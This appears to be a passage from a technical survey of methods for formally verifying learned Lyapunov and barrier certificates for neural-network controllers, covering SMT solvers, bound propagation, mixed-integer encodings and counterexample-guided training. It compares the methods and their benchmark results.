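The proof then shows only that the state ends up near the equilibrium. The state may settle at another equilibrium inside the ball, or leave the ball on a different side. Suppose V = x₁² + 10x₂² and the ball has radius 0.1. V can be as large as 0.1 in the ball, so the proof shows only that the state eventually stays in the set where V ≤ 0.1, which extends to |x₁| = 0.316.

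Chang and colleagues regard the states in the ball as physically insignificant disturbances, though whether they are depends on the machine. For their pendulum, the final check used ε = 0.04. The query compares ε with a sum of squares, so the check excludes states within a radius of 0.2, including angles of up to 11 degrees. Their pseudocode instead calls ε a radius, which would make the limit about 2 degrees.

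The other response is to prove stability near the equilibrium separately. Liu and colleagues write the closed loop as f(x) = Ax + g(x), where A is the matrix of slopes of f at the equilibrium and g is the remainder, which vanishes faster than x. If the linear part is stable, then for any positive definite matrix Q, such as the identity, standard software finds a matrix P with PA + AᵀP = −Q. For the quadratic function V_P = xᵀPx,

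dV_P/dt = −xᵀQx + 2xᵀPg(x).

The first term is at most −λ‖x‖², where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Q, so it is enough to show that 2xᵀPg(x) ≤ r‖x‖² for some r slightly below λ. But both sides are zero at the equilibrium, so dReal again cannot prove the inequality.

The mean value theorem removes the common factor. Since g(0) = 0, the length of Pg(x) is at most ‖x‖ times the largest value of ‖P·Dg‖ on the line from 0 to x, where Dg is the matrix of slopes of g. The inequality therefore follows if

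2‖P·Dg(x)‖ ≤ r

throughout a set V_P ≤ c. At the equilibrium the left side is zero and the right side is a fixed positive number. The margin no longer vanishes, and dReal can answer unsat with the equilibrium included.

For dx/dt = −x + x³ with Q = 1, A is −1, P is 1/2 and Dg is 3x². With r = 0.9999, the new condition is 3x² ≤ 0.9999, which proves convergence from any starting point with |x| up to 0.577. The original inequality holds for |x| almost up to 1, so using slopes loses 42% of the interval, but it covers the part that the solver could not.

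The proof occasionally covers every starting state. Liu and colleagues consider a pendulum with a linear controller, dx₁/dt = x₂ and dx₂/dt = sin x₁ − x₂ − 4.4142x₁ − 2.3163x₂. The remainder after linearization is sin x₁ − x₁, whose slope lies between −2 and 0 for every angle. The left side of the condition therefore never exceeds about 0.975, and dReal proved stability from every starting state within a millisecond.

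More often, a second function has to extend the local result. The solver checks that the neural candidate W falls at no less than a fixed rate wherever c₁ ≤ W ≤ c₂, that the set W ≤ c₁ lies inside the proved set V_P ≤ c, and that the set W ≤ c₂ does not touch the boundary of the region. Trajectories that start with W ≤ c₂ then reach the set W ≤ c₁ in finite time, and the quadratic function proves that they converge to the equilibrium.

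The repair fails if the linear part is not strictly stable. The system dx/dt = −x³ converges to zero, but its slope there is zero, so no suitable P exists. With V = x² and δ = 0.001, the loosened query holds for |x| up to 0.15. Z3 could settle this case because the system is polynomial.

In *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems*, Bechihi and Kapnopoulos (2025) form the candidate Lyapunov function V by adding a quadratic term to the squared output of a network. They choose the term so that, near the equilibrium, V falls at a rate of about α‖x‖² for a known positive α. Bounds on the weights and dynamics then give a ball in which V provably falls. Outside the ball, dReal checks small squares around the training points in parallel. If it cannot verify a square, the program drops that square's training point and every point with a higher V. The method certified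 neural candidates with one layer of 512 tanh units, though only for systems with two state variables.

### Results from Neural Lyapunov Control to LyZNet

In 2019, Chang and colleagues showed that dReal could check jointly trained controllers and neural Lyapunov functions on standard control problems. The Lyapunov functions were two-layer tanh networks, and the controllers were mostly linear. The times below cover the full procedure and are presumably in seconds.

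| System | State variables | Training time | Solver time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 25.5 | 0.6 |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 36.3 | 0.2 |
| Two-link robot balancing | 4 | 6,000 | 458 |
| Ducted fan in hover | 6 | 1,455 | 51 |

The pendulum proof establishes the conditions within a distance of 6 from the equilibrium, except in the excluded ball. The proofs for the robot and the fan use slightly relaxed conditions to avoid numerical problems in dReal, so they do not establish the exact conditions. The robot proof took nine times as long as the fan proof even though the robot has fewer state variables, so dimension alone does not determine the running time.

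The Python tool LyZNet, which Liu, Meng and colleagues (2024) present in *LyZNet*, aims for larger regions and includes the equilibrium. It trains a network W to satisfy Zubov's equation,

dW/dt = −Ψ(x)(1 − W(x)),

where Ψ is a chosen function that is positive away from the equilibrium. The solution is zero at the equilibrium and approaches 1 at the edge of the region of attraction, so the states with W < 1 are exactly that region. For dx/dt = −x + x³ and Ψ = 2x², the solution is W = x², and W < 1 gives the correct interval from −1 to 1. A trained network only approximates the solution, so the solver has to find the highest level that it can prove.

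The next table shows the share of the true region of attraction certified by LyZNet and by sum-of-squares polynomials of degree six. The Van der Pol oscillator runs in reverse time, which makes its equilibrium stable. A larger μ makes the region harder to approximate.

| System | LyZNet | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol, μ = 1 | 94.8% | 94.1% |
| Van der Pol, μ = 3 | 85.2% | 70.9% |
| Two-machine power system | 82.3% | 18.5% |

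The neural certificates gain most on the power system, whose equations contain sines. The sum-of-squares method had to replace the sines with polynomial approximations, while dReal handled them directly. Liu and colleagues took between 442 and 3,375 seconds to verify networks with two layers of 30 units for these systems on a 2020 laptop.

### What makes a query slow

A solver needs only one small box to find a solution, but it must rule out every box to prove that none exists. Zufferey (2016) points out that the number of boxes can be exponential. Like the number of grid points, it grows with every added state variable, although pruning and using larger boxes reduce it where the margin is wide.

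The network adds to the solver's work because each state variable appears in it many times, and each appearance widens the enclosure. For example, the three-ReLU controller with the spike is u = −x on both sides of the spike. To the left, all three units are zero, so a single box from 0.1 to 0.604 is enough to prove that V = x² falls. To the right, the three units are positive and cancel exactly, but the cancellation is lost in interval arithmetic, which encloses the spike term between −1,410w and 1,410w on a box of width w. The box therefore has to be narrower than x/1,410, and without pruning the solver needs about 700 boxes to cover the range from 0.606 to 1.

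In deeper networks, each layer starts from the ranges already widened by the previous layer. In *Towards Learning and Verifying Maximal Neural Lyapunov Functions*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2023) measured dReal's times for the Van der Pol oscillator with μ = 1, training each network in three ways.

| Hidden layers | Parameters | Solver time (seconds) | Share of region certified |
|---|---|---|---|
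| Two of 10 units | 151 | 24–46 | 85–87% |
| Two of 30 units | 1,051 | 538–3,207 | 92–94% |
| Three of 10 units | 261 | 8,416–51,301 | 93–96% |

The third layer increased verification time far more than the extra width did, although the deeper network had a quarter as many parameters. Verification time also depended on training. Among the three-layer networks, one fitted only to simulated values took 51,301 seconds to verify, while one trained directly on Zubov's equation took 8,416. The equation includes the slope of W, so training on it probably left fewer irregularities in dW/dt for the solver to resolve. The network trained on the equation also had a slightly smaller certified region.

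These limits affect what researchers choose to verify. In *Neural Lyapunov Control for Nonlinear Systems with Unstructured Uncertainties*, Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2023) first trained a pendulum certificate with three layers of 64 units. They had to shorten their networks before dReal could handle the query, and they excluded a ball of radius 0.3. The solver then found no counterexample in a region covering about 35% of the state space. The region for the larger networks had covered 37%, but it was checked only on a mesh.

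The size of the region can matter as much as its dimension. Liu and colleagues tested LyZNet's local check on a system with ten state variables, using a quadratic V. dReal finished in 0.19 seconds on the box from −1 to 1 along each axis and in 4.3 seconds on the box from −4 to 4, but it had not finished after 12 hours on the box from −10 to 10. The system is linear apart from a few small squared terms, whose slopes grow with the state. In the small box, these slopes stay far below the permitted limit, so wide enclosures are enough. In the largest box, the slopes exceed the limit at some states, and the solver has to work close to the threshold.

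The same large box took 2 seconds when LyZNet treated the system as five connected pairs of variables. Liu and colleagues applied this idea to a network of ten Van der Pol oscillators, with 20 state variables in total, in *Compositionally Verifiable Vector Neural Lyapunov Functions* (2024). Each oscillator i has its own certificate Vᵢ. For each connection from an oscillator j, the solver proves an upper limit gᵢⱼ on how fast that connection can push Vᵢ up. It then checks that Vᵢ would fall even if every connection reached its limit at once:

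∇Vᵢ(xᵢ)·fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σⱼ gᵢⱼ < 0.

Each query involves two or four variables instead of 20. The checks still took between 5 and 13 hours for the sparser of two networks. Adding up the worst cases also shrinks the certified region, because the connections rarely all reach their limits together. With two layers of 30 units, the certified levels of W were between 0.20 and 0.30, compared with 0.87 for a single oscillator with μ = 1. In the denser network, certificates with two layers of 20 units yielded no certified region, but those with two layers of 30 units yielded one.

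## Proof by interval and linear bounds

dReal treats a neural network as one long formula in which the same state variable may appear hundreds of times. Verifiers designed for neural networks go through the network layer by layer and compute limits on what each layer can output. This is bound propagation. It consists mostly of matrix multiplications, so a graphics processor can handle many boxes at once.

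### Ranges through a layer

A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, adds a vector b, and applies ReLU or tanh to each result. Suppose the input lies in a box with centre c and radius r, where r lists the half-widths of the box. Then Wx + b lies in the box with

new centre = Wc + b, new radius = |W|r,

where |W| is W with all minus signs removed. The radius covers the worst case, in which every input moves as far as it can in the direction that pushes the output the same way. ReLU never falls when its input rises, so it turns the range [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. The same reasoning works for tanh.

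These rules are sound, but chaining them can lose a lot of information. For example, the box [0.62, 0.63] lies to the right of the three-ReLU controller's spike, so the spike term is exactly zero there and u = −x. The first layer produces the ranges [0.016, 0.026], [0.015, 0.025] and [0.014, 0.024]. All are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. The output layer multiplies the three units by 705, −1,410 and 705, which gives the spike term an interval with centre 0 and radius (705 + 1,410 + 705) × 0.005 = 14.1. With −x included, interval arithmetic encloses u between −14.73 and 13.48, although its true range is −0.63 to −0.62.

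This is the dependency problem. All three units rise and fall together with x, but the interval rule allows the first to be at its maximum while the second is at its minimum.

### Bounds that keep track of the state

Linear bound propagation stores two linear functions of x for each unit, one that is never above the unit's output and one that is never below it. On the box [0.62, 0.63], all three units are active, so both functions equal the output exactly. The output layer then computes

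705(x − 0.604) − 1,410(x − 0.605) + 705(x − 0.606) = 0,

which leaves u = −x. The same cancellation works on the whole range from 0.606 to 1, so one box replaces the 700 or so that plain interval arithmetic needed.

If the input z of a ReLU can be negative or positive, with l < 0 < u, the unit is undecided and no single line describes it. But two lines enclose it:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

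The upper line joins the two endpoints of the graph. To bound the network's output from above, the verifier uses the upper line for units with positive weights and the lower line for units with negative weights.

On the box [0.600, 0.610], all three units are undecided. The upper lines for the first and third units add up to 705(x − 0.600), and the lower line for the middle unit contributes −1,410α(x − 0.605). With α = 0 or α = 1, the bound on the spike term is 7.05, no better than interval arithmetic. With α = ½, x cancels and the bound falls to 3.525, still above the true maximum of 0.705. Since every α gives a valid bound, a verifier can search for the best one by gradient descent without risking a false proof.

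### Branch and bound

If a bound is too loose to prove the inequality on a box, the verifier splits the box, as dReal does, and bounds each part separately. It stops if it finds a state that violates the inequality. Testing the midpoint of [0.600, 0.610] is enough to refute V = x².

Suppose retraining lowers the spike from 0.705 to 0.5. Then u is −0.105 at the peak, so V falls everywhere except at the origin. For x between 0.1 and 1, dV/dt = 2x·u(x), so the verifier only has to show that u is negative. Treating this range as a single box gives an upper bound on u of more than 200. Splitting it at 0.605, where the middle unit switches on, gives upper bounds of −0.100 on the left and −0.105 on the right, which completes the proof. Always splitting boxes in the middle would also work but would take more boxes.

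The verifier α,β-CROWN can split a problem into two cases by the sign of one unit's input, using extra multipliers (the β in its name) to account for the sign in each case. It can also split the box of states directly, which is often practical in control because there are few state variables. But with ten variables, halving every side of a box already produces 1,024 smaller boxes.

### Discrete time: the 2024 method

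In discrete time, the decrease condition depends on the values of V at two successive states, not on its slope. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) used α,β-CROWN to verify this condition for neural controllers with nonlinear dynamics. Earlier work used either SMT solvers, which in practice could handle only simple controllers, or mixed-integer programs, which required piecewise-linear approximations of the dynamics.

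They also introduced the combined condition, which exempts states with V ≥ ρ. The verifier therefore accepts a small box if it can prove either that V ≥ ρ throughout the box or that the other requirements hold there. It gives priority to splits at the equilibrium, where the decrease is close to zero and the bounds must be tightest.

The combined condition can certify more states than the earlier approach, which certifies only a sublevel set inside the box. For example, consider x_next = 0.9x in the plane, with V = x₁² + x₂² and a square box where both coordinates range from −1 to 1. The earlier approach certifies only the disc of radius 1, but the combined condition certifies the entire square because every next state is also in the square.

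Yang and colleagues also handled controllers that receive measurements instead of the full state. A second network estimates the state, and the verifier treats the estimation error as additional state variables. They describe their proofs for a pendulum and a planar quadrotor as the first for neural controllers and state estimators of this kind.

### Continuous time: bounding the slope of V

In continuous time, the verifier has to bound ∇V(x)·f(x). For a network with one hidden layer, V(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ tanh(zᵢ) with zᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼxⱼ + bᵢ, the chain rule gives

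dV/dt = Σⱼ Σᵢ wᵢAᵢⱼ(1 − tanh²(zᵢ))·fⱼ(x).

Bound propagation already provides linear bounds on zᵢ and fⱼ. The verifier also needs bounds on the slope of tanh and on the products.

The slope of tanh, 1 − tanh²(z), is a bell-shaped curve. In their 2025 work on two-stage training, Li and colleagues bounded this curve directly, which avoids the errors that accumulate when a verifier bounds tanh first and then its square. Where the curve is convex, the line joining its end points lies above it and any tangent lies below it. Where it is concave, the joining line lies below it and any tangent lies above it. For z between 1 and 2, the upper bound falls from 0.420 to 0.071, and the lower bound, the tangent at 1.5, falls from 0.344 to 0.017. Plain interval arithmetic would only establish that the slope is between 0.071 and 0.420 throughout.

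For a product pq with p between p₁ and p₂ and q between q₁ and q₂, the quantity (p₂ − p)(q − q₁) cannot be negative. Multiplying it out gives

pq ≤ p₂q + q₁p − p₂q₁,

which is linear in p and q. At the midpoint of both ranges, the bound is too high by a quarter of the product of their widths, so halving both ranges reduces this error by a factor of four. Li and colleagues blame these products for the method's difficulty in higher dimensions.

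The proof establishes two conditions for levels c₁ < c₂. V must decrease along trajectories wherever it lies between c₁ and c₂ in the box, and the velocity must point inwards wherever V is at most c₂ on the box's boundary. Trajectories that start in the box with V at most c₂ then reach the set V ≤ c₁ in finite time and stay there. The excluded region near the equilibrium is a sublevel set of V, so trajectories cannot leave it, whereas they might leave an excluded ball.

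Small violations often remain near the two levels after training. When the verifier finds one, it raises c₁ or lowers c₂ to exclude it. Boxes that have already passed remain valid because the new band lies inside the old one. Searching for the levels by bisection would require a new verification run for each trial value.

### Regions and running times

The next table lists the systems for which Li and colleagues proved their certificates. The volumes are averages over five training runs. The earlier methods all worked in discrete time.

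| System | State variables | Certified volume | Largest earlier average | dReal (seconds) | α,β-CROWN (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 57.6 | 20.2 | 39,265 | 3.9 |
| Double integrator | 2 | 302.5 | 130.3 | 359 | 3.0 |
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 2,947 | 488 | 1,480 | 3.6 |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 2 | 1,169 | 306 | 1,709 | 3.9 |
| Path tracking, looser steering limit | 2 | 122 | 24 | 114 | 3.8 |
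| Path tracking, tighter steering limit | 2 | 74 | 15 | 142 | 3.7 |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 306 | 0.93 | no answer | 76,443 |

Li and colleagues summarise their speed-up over dReal as 40 to 10,000 times, although the smallest ratio in their own results is 30. Part of the speed-up probably comes from hardware, since dReal does not use a graphics processor. They also say their regions are 5 to 150,000 times larger than earlier ones, but for three of the two-variable systems the regions were only 2.3 to 3.8 times larger.

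Going from two state variables to four increased the running time from about 4 seconds to 21 hours, and Li and colleagues could not prove convergence with six. Gradient search found no violations of the certificates for a planar vertical-takeoff aircraft and a ducted fan, but these certificates are not formally proven. The same is true of the full region for the planar quadrotor, which accounts for the 150,000-fold gain. For the quadrotor, the verifier took 58 hours to check only the states with V between 0.2 and 0.20001. This shows that trajectories starting with V at most 0.2 never leave that set, but not that they converge.

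The largest system was a three-dimensional quadrotor with 12 state variables. Longer gradient searches often still found violations, so training did not reliably produce even a numerically valid certificate. More than a million simulated trajectories all converged. If their starting states were drawn independently, the zero-failure bound limits the share of failing trajectories to about 14 in a million, with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶. This result is evidence about the simulated controller and does not depend on V.

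In the proved cases, the excluded set V ≤ c₁ took up less than 0.1% of the certified region's volume. In one example with a pole on a cart, it took up 0.003%. That system has four dimensions, so an excluded set with the same shape as the certified region would be about 7% as wide.

Li and colleagues also found a mistake in the published code for *Neural Lyapunov Control*. Its path-tracking controller always outputs zero at the target state, but staying on a curved path requires a nonzero steering command. The target is therefore not an equilibrium, and the stability guarantee does not apply. Li and colleagues' own controller produces the correct command at the target for any choice of weights.

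### Ten state variables with a contraction condition

The form of the condition can matter more than the number of variables. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) certifies contraction, which means that any two trajectories approach each other exponentially. A second neural network learns the measure of distance, which can vary from state to state.

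For one state variable, let Θ be the local scale of distance, Θ̇ its rate of change along the motion, J the slope of f, and c the required rate of contraction. The usual condition is

S = Θ²J + JΘ² + ΘΘ̇ + Θ̇Θ + 2cΘ² ≤ 0.

Collecting terms gives S = 2Θ(Θ̇ + Θ(J + c)), the same function with fewer repeated variables. With Θ in [0.5, 1], Θ̇ in [−2, −1.5], J in [−1, 1] and c = 0.5, interval arithmetic encloses the original expression between −5.75 and 1.5 and the rewritten one between −5 and 0, so only the rewritten one proves the condition.

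With n state variables, the condition applies to an n × n matrix, and the verifier encloses each entry in a range. For n = 10, setting every entry to one end of its range gives 2¹⁰⁰ possible matrices. Harapanahalli and colleagues use a theorem by Rohn to reduce the check to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 matrices. They trained and certified a controller for a quadrotor with ten state variables in 644 seconds on a desktop computer, after dividing the region into only 100 boxes.

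So few boxes were probably enough for two reasons. Training minimised the same bounds that the verifier uses, and the contraction condition involves the slopes of f, so its margin does not have to shrink to zero at the equilibrium, whereas a Lyapunov function's margin does.

However, this result is weaker than proving a region of attraction. Harapanahalli and colleagues did not prove that trajectories stay in the certified region, and in simulations some left it and later returned. The guarantee covers two trajectories only while both of them, and a shortest path between them, remain inside the region. It also assumes that the commands are unlimited.

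### Mixed-integer encoding

For ReLU networks, a verifier can avoid loose bounds altogether. A unit y = max(0, z) with z between l < 0 and u > 0 satisfies

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ uδ, y ≤ z − l(1 − δ), with δ equal to 0 or 1.

If δ = 1, the second and fourth constraints force y = z. If δ = 0, the first and third force y = 0. The constraints therefore describe the unit exactly. If the rest of the closed loop is linear, a mixed-integer solver can maximise the change in V and prove that the maximum is negative.

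If δ can take any value between 0 and 1, the encoding becomes a relaxation again. Eliminating δ gives y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), the same upper line that bound propagation uses. The solver starts from this relaxation and branches on the values of δ until the answer is exact.

With V = |x|, dV/dt is u(x) for positive x. On the range from 0.1 to 1, the solver would find the maximum, +0.1, at the peak of the original spike. Three units have eight on-off combinations, but only four can occur here because the units switch on in order as x increases. In larger networks, tight values of l and u settle in advance whether many units are on or off, which also reduces the number of combinations.

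The encoding is exact only for piecewise-linear functions. If an engineer replaces the sine in a pendulum's equations with line segments, the proof applies only to the approximation unless the constraints also bound the error.

### Enumerating the linear pieces

Another exact approach lists the regions on which a ReLU network is linear. If V is such a network, its gradient p is constant on each region. The smallest value of V on a region occurs at a corner, so checking the corners shows whether V is positive. The decrease condition becomes p·f(x) < 0, where only f can be nonlinear.

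*Hyperlyve* (Wayment, Yarbrough et al., 2026) applied this to networks with one hidden layer. For V = |x₁| + … + |x₁₀| and dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ³, its program checked 1,024 pieces in 115 seconds, while α,β-CROWN took 740 seconds. With four state variables and 80 units, the program checked 876,655 pieces in 25 minutes, while α,β-CROWN gave no answer within two hours.

The comparison favours Hyperlyve because Hyperlyve searches for the maximum of p·f(x) with a sampling-based optimiser, which is certain to find the maximum only as the number of samples goes to infinity. A run that finds no violation shows that the decrease condition is numerically valid but does not formally prove it, although Wayment and colleagues call the method sound and complete.

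The follow-up by Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), also called *Hyperlyve*, closes this gap by applying linear bounds and branch-and-bound to each piece. It also handles networks with several hidden layers. Each piece of a later layer lies inside a piece of the previous layer, so separate processors can work on the pieces without coordination.

The comparison used the same valid ReLU certificates for every verifier, with a limit of one hour. Hyperlyve ran on a 64-core processor, and the other two tools had a graphics processor.

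| System | State variables | α,β-CROWN (seconds) | VibeCheck (seconds) | Hyperlyve (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dx/dt = −x + xy, dy/dt = −y | 2 | 9.8 | 5.6 | 3.1 |
| Lorenz system | 3 | 32.7 | 8.4 | 11.7 |
| Two-link robot arm | 4 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 | 143 |
| Epidemic on a network | 5 | 140 | over 3,600 | 3.2 |
| Epidemic on a network | 10 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 | about 3 |

The ten-variable result is only limited evidence that the method scales to high dimensions. Infection levels cannot be negative, so the infection-free equilibrium is a corner of the region, and a simple weighted sum of the levels can be a Lyapunov function. The learned certificates for this system had only about 100 pieces, compared with about 10,900 for the three-variable Lorenz system.

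The system in the first row is the one with no polynomial Lyapunov function. Hyperlyve proved a ReLU certificate for it on the square from −10 to 10. The proof establishes convergence only from sublevel sets inside the square, and only as far as a tiny box around the equilibrium, which the proof excludes. Yarbrough and colleagues treat the whole square as certified, but a trajectory starting at (10, 10) leaves it at once, since dx/dt = 90 there. Comparing the square's area with the regions of attraction that other tools certify is therefore misleading.

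For barrier functions, the verifier only needs to check the pieces that the boundary h = 0 passes through. In *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, Ren, Xue and colleagues prove that trajectories cannot leave the set h ≥ 0 if and only if p·f(x) ≥ 0 at every boundary state of each such piece, including corners. Their program finds one piece on the boundary and moves from neighbour to neighbour until it has covered the boundary. An earlier exact condition from Zhang and colleagues also required checking combinations of pieces that meet, and n pieces can have up to 2ⁿ − 1 such combinations.

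At the top corner of the diamond-shaped barrier 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|, no command satisfies the inequalities for both neighbouring pieces, so the certificate fails this condition there.

### Which methods are sound and complete

Apart from rounding errors, the methods compare as follows.

| Method | Sound | Complete |
|---|---|---|
| One pass of interval or linear bounds | Yes, for any network whose operations the tool can bound | No |
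| Linear bounds with branch and bound | Yes, for the same networks | For ReLU networks with piecewise-linear dynamics, if the tool can split every unit; for smooth functions, only if the worst value is not exactly zero |
| Mixed-integer encoding | Yes, for ReLU networks with piecewise-linear dynamics | Yes, for the same systems |
| Wayment and colleagues | For positivity but not for the decrease condition; ReLU networks with one hidden layer | For positivity only |
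| Yarbrough and colleagues | Yes, outside the excluded box, for ReLU certificates with smooth dynamics | With unlimited splitting, if the worst value outside the box is not exactly zero |
| Ren and colleagues | Yes, for ReLU barrier functions, if the solver used on each piece is sound | If that solver is complete |

An exact zero is a problem because the upper bound can keep approaching zero without ever becoming negative. Yarbrough and colleagues state a completeness theorem that includes certificates that stay constant along some trajectories, but their proof requires V to strictly decrease. They also argue that checking positivity or decrease is co-NP-complete for ReLU certificates, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

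### Competition results

The annual VNN-COMP competition compares neural network verifiers on shared problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, in which the organisers ran every tool on standard cloud hardware. According to Yarbrough and colleagues, α,β-CROWN came first and VibeCheck second.

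The competition's Lyapunov benchmark is called lsnc, for Lyapunov-stable neural control. Wizwand's *Neural Network Verification on lsnc VNN-COMP*, a leaderboard that collects published results, lists 40 verified properties for α,β-CROWN and 15 for the verifier PyRAT as of December 2025. It does not give the total number of properties, so solve rates cannot be calculated from these counts. The leaderboard also lists Clip-and-Verify, an extension that uses linear bounds to cut away parts of a box that need no further checking. Clip-and-Verify verified the same 40 properties with 5.3 million subproblems instead of 142 million, but the time fell only from 115 to 84 seconds.

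## Training against a verifier

When a verifier rejects a candidate, it usually returns a state at which a condition fails. Researchers add this state to the training data and train again. This learner-verifier loop, which many papers call counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), is now the usual way to obtain a learned certificate with a proof. *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (2023) reports that training on a fixed set of random states "fails to learn verifiable Lyapunov functions".

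### The loop step by step

Chang and colleagues used such a loop in 2019, with dReal as the verifier. Much of the later practice follows Abate, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks*. Their procedure, for a system whose controller is already fixed, has four steps:

1. Draw random states from the region.
2. Train V by gradient descent until the conditions hold at all of them.
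3. Ask an SMT solver for a state anywhere in the region at which a condition fails.
4. If the solver proves that there is none, stop. Otherwise, add the counterexample and some points around it to the training states, and return to step 2.

They demonstrated the method on dx/dt = −x + xy, dy/dt = −y, which has no polynomial Lyapunov function for the whole plane, though a quadratic V is enough on a disc of radius 100. The solver, Z3, refuted the first two candidates and proved the third valid. Z3 is exact for polynomials, so the proof includes the equilibrium.

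A learner can correct V at one state and leave violations at nearby states. The solver then returns a long series of counterexamples that lie close together. To prevent this, Abate and colleagues add 20 random states from the neighbourhood of each counterexample in step 4. V may already satisfy the conditions at some of these states, which does no harm because the proof does not use the training states.

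Only the last verification proves stability, no matter how many states were used in training, because each round of training changes the weights and earlier verifications therefore applied to different functions. The training procedure needs no guarantee of its own, since a sound verifier rejects any false candidate that training produces.

Verification is the slow step, so the α,β-CROWN tutorial by Li and colleagues puts faster checks first. Gradient search looks for a counterexample, then a single pass of linear bounds attempts a proof, and branch and bound starts only if both are inconclusive.

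### How the loop can fail

Changing V to fix a violation at one state can cause a violation at another. In the system above, V = x² + y² rises at the state (2.2, 1.5), where dV/dt = +0.34. Changing V to x² + 0.4xy + y² lowers dV/dt there to −0.32. But the same change raises dV/dt from −0.5 to +0.1 at (−2, 1.5), so the solver can return that state as the next counterexample.

The loop may never end, even when every repair is an improvement. Suppose the learner searches only among functions V = x² + cy² on the disc of radius 100, where V is valid if c is above about 2,499. The solver always returns the worst violation, and the learner raises c until dV/dt is exactly zero at that point. Starting from c = 1, eight repairs bring c to about 2,498. Later repairs bring it closer to the required value but never past it. If the learner instead raises c by 1% more than each counterexample requires,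 eight repairs produce a valid V. Providing this extra increase is one use of the margins in the training loss.

Solver tolerance can also make the loop run forever, even when V is valid. If dReal returns a false counterexample, a loss without a margin is already zero at that state, so training leaves V unchanged and dReal returns the same counterexample again. An exact verifier keeps false counterexamples out of the training data and lets training stop as soon as V is valid, which is one reason Yarbrough and colleagues put theirs inside the loop. Before adding a genuine counterexample, they search nearby for the worst violation, which gives the learner a stronger signal.

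The learner may also overfit to the counterexamples as they accumulate. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) warns that gradient descent on a growing training set can cause large violations away from the samples. It instead minimises the worst violation directly, without accumulating a training set. *PolarNet* (2026) reviews other methods that estimate the region of attraction during training and sample in and around it so that the region grows.

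Termination proofs exist for restricted problems. *Counter-example guided inductive synthesis of control Lyapunov functions for uncertain systems* (2023) considers systems whose matrices are only known to lie in a bounded set, and each counterexample is a pair of matrices. Handling one pair also handles all pairs within some distance of it, so if a solution exists, the loop ends after finitely many rounds. Neural certificates have no comparable guarantee, and programs stop after a set number of rounds.

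### The Fossil tools

Abate and colleagues stopped after 100 rounds and allowed 30 seconds for verification. On a disc of radius 500, a network with one layer of 50 squaring units succeeded in 12 seconds, but one with two units did not succeed within these limits. They suggest that small networks may lack flexibility, but either network outputs a quadratic in x and y, and two units are enough to represent any positive one. The additional units probably made training easier. Networks with two hidden layers, which can represent polynomials of degree four, all failed at radius 200 and above.

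The radius of the disc also overstates the size of the region where the proof guarantees convergence. With V = x² + 2,500y² on the disc of radius 100, the largest sublevel set inside the disc is an ellipse with semi-axes of 100 along x and 2 along y, which covers 2% of the disc.

The same group developed the method into a software tool, Fossil. *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023) presents the second version, which can train a controller together with the certificate. The user can also specify a set of starting states, and the tool then proves that this set lies inside a valid sublevel set. Other certificates cover safety, reaching a goal, and combinations of these with stability.

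Fossil 2.0 has two components between the learner and the verifier. One rounds the network's coefficients before verification, because very small coefficients slow the solver down. The proof therefore applies to the rounded function. The other surrounds each counterexample with random points and follows the gradient towards a larger violation.

Edwards and colleagues ran 26 benchmarks, mostly with two or three state variables, ten times each. They allowed 25 rounds, or 100 for certificates made of two functions. Most benchmarks succeeded every time. The lowest success rate was 50%, for a region of attraction that had to contain several separate sets of starting states. They also gave four problems to the first version. On the hardest, a barrier function with two hidden layers, the success rate rose from 50% with the first version to 100% with the new one, and the average time fell from 102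 to 14 seconds. They expect the solver to remain the obstacle in higher dimensions.

Later work has mostly tried to give the verifier an easier problem.

### Conditions built into the network

As with Richards and colleagues' network, a suitable form makes V positive for any weights and leaves only the decrease condition to check. Ledesma Martin and Pauli compared several such forms in November 2026. The most successful, a Polyak-Łojasiewicz network or PLNet, is

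V(x) = ½‖G(x) − G(0)‖²,

where G is a network whose layers guarantee that the distance between two outputs is between μ and ν times the distance between the inputs. V therefore lies between ½μ²‖x‖² and ½ν²‖x‖² for any weights. With μ = 0.5 and ν = 2, the values in the main experiments, V is between 0.125‖x‖² and 2‖x‖².

They also tested input-convex networks, whose output is a convex function of the state, and ordinary ReLU networks. For both, they could make the output positive by replacing negative values with zero and adding a small term that grows with distance from the origin. The baseline was a fixed quadratic V.

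The two systems were an inverted pendulum and a vehicle following a circular path, both in discrete time with two state variables. The controller, a ReLU network with 177 parameters, first learned to imitate a standard linear controller. V was then trained alone, and finally V and the controller were trained together in a loop with a mixed-integer verifier. After accepting the initial square, the verifier checked successive rings around it, without retraining, until one failed. The table gives averages over five runs. The first area in each pair is the certified region inside the initial square, and the second is the region after expansion.

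| Form of V | Pendulum: areas | Pendulum: rounds | Path: areas | Path: rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLNet | 132 / 821 | 1.0 | 13.6 / 24.2 | 1.4 |
| Fixed quadratic | 60 / 324 | 1.0 | 12.1 / 55.8 | 1.0 |
| Convex network, absolute-value term | 50 / 256 | 5.4 | 8.7 / 13.0 | 3.4 |
| Convex network, squared term | 34 / 212 | 5.3 | 9.3 / 16.2 | 4.2 |
| ReLU network, positivity checked | 40 / 194 | 5.4 | 9.8 / 16.0 | 5.4 |
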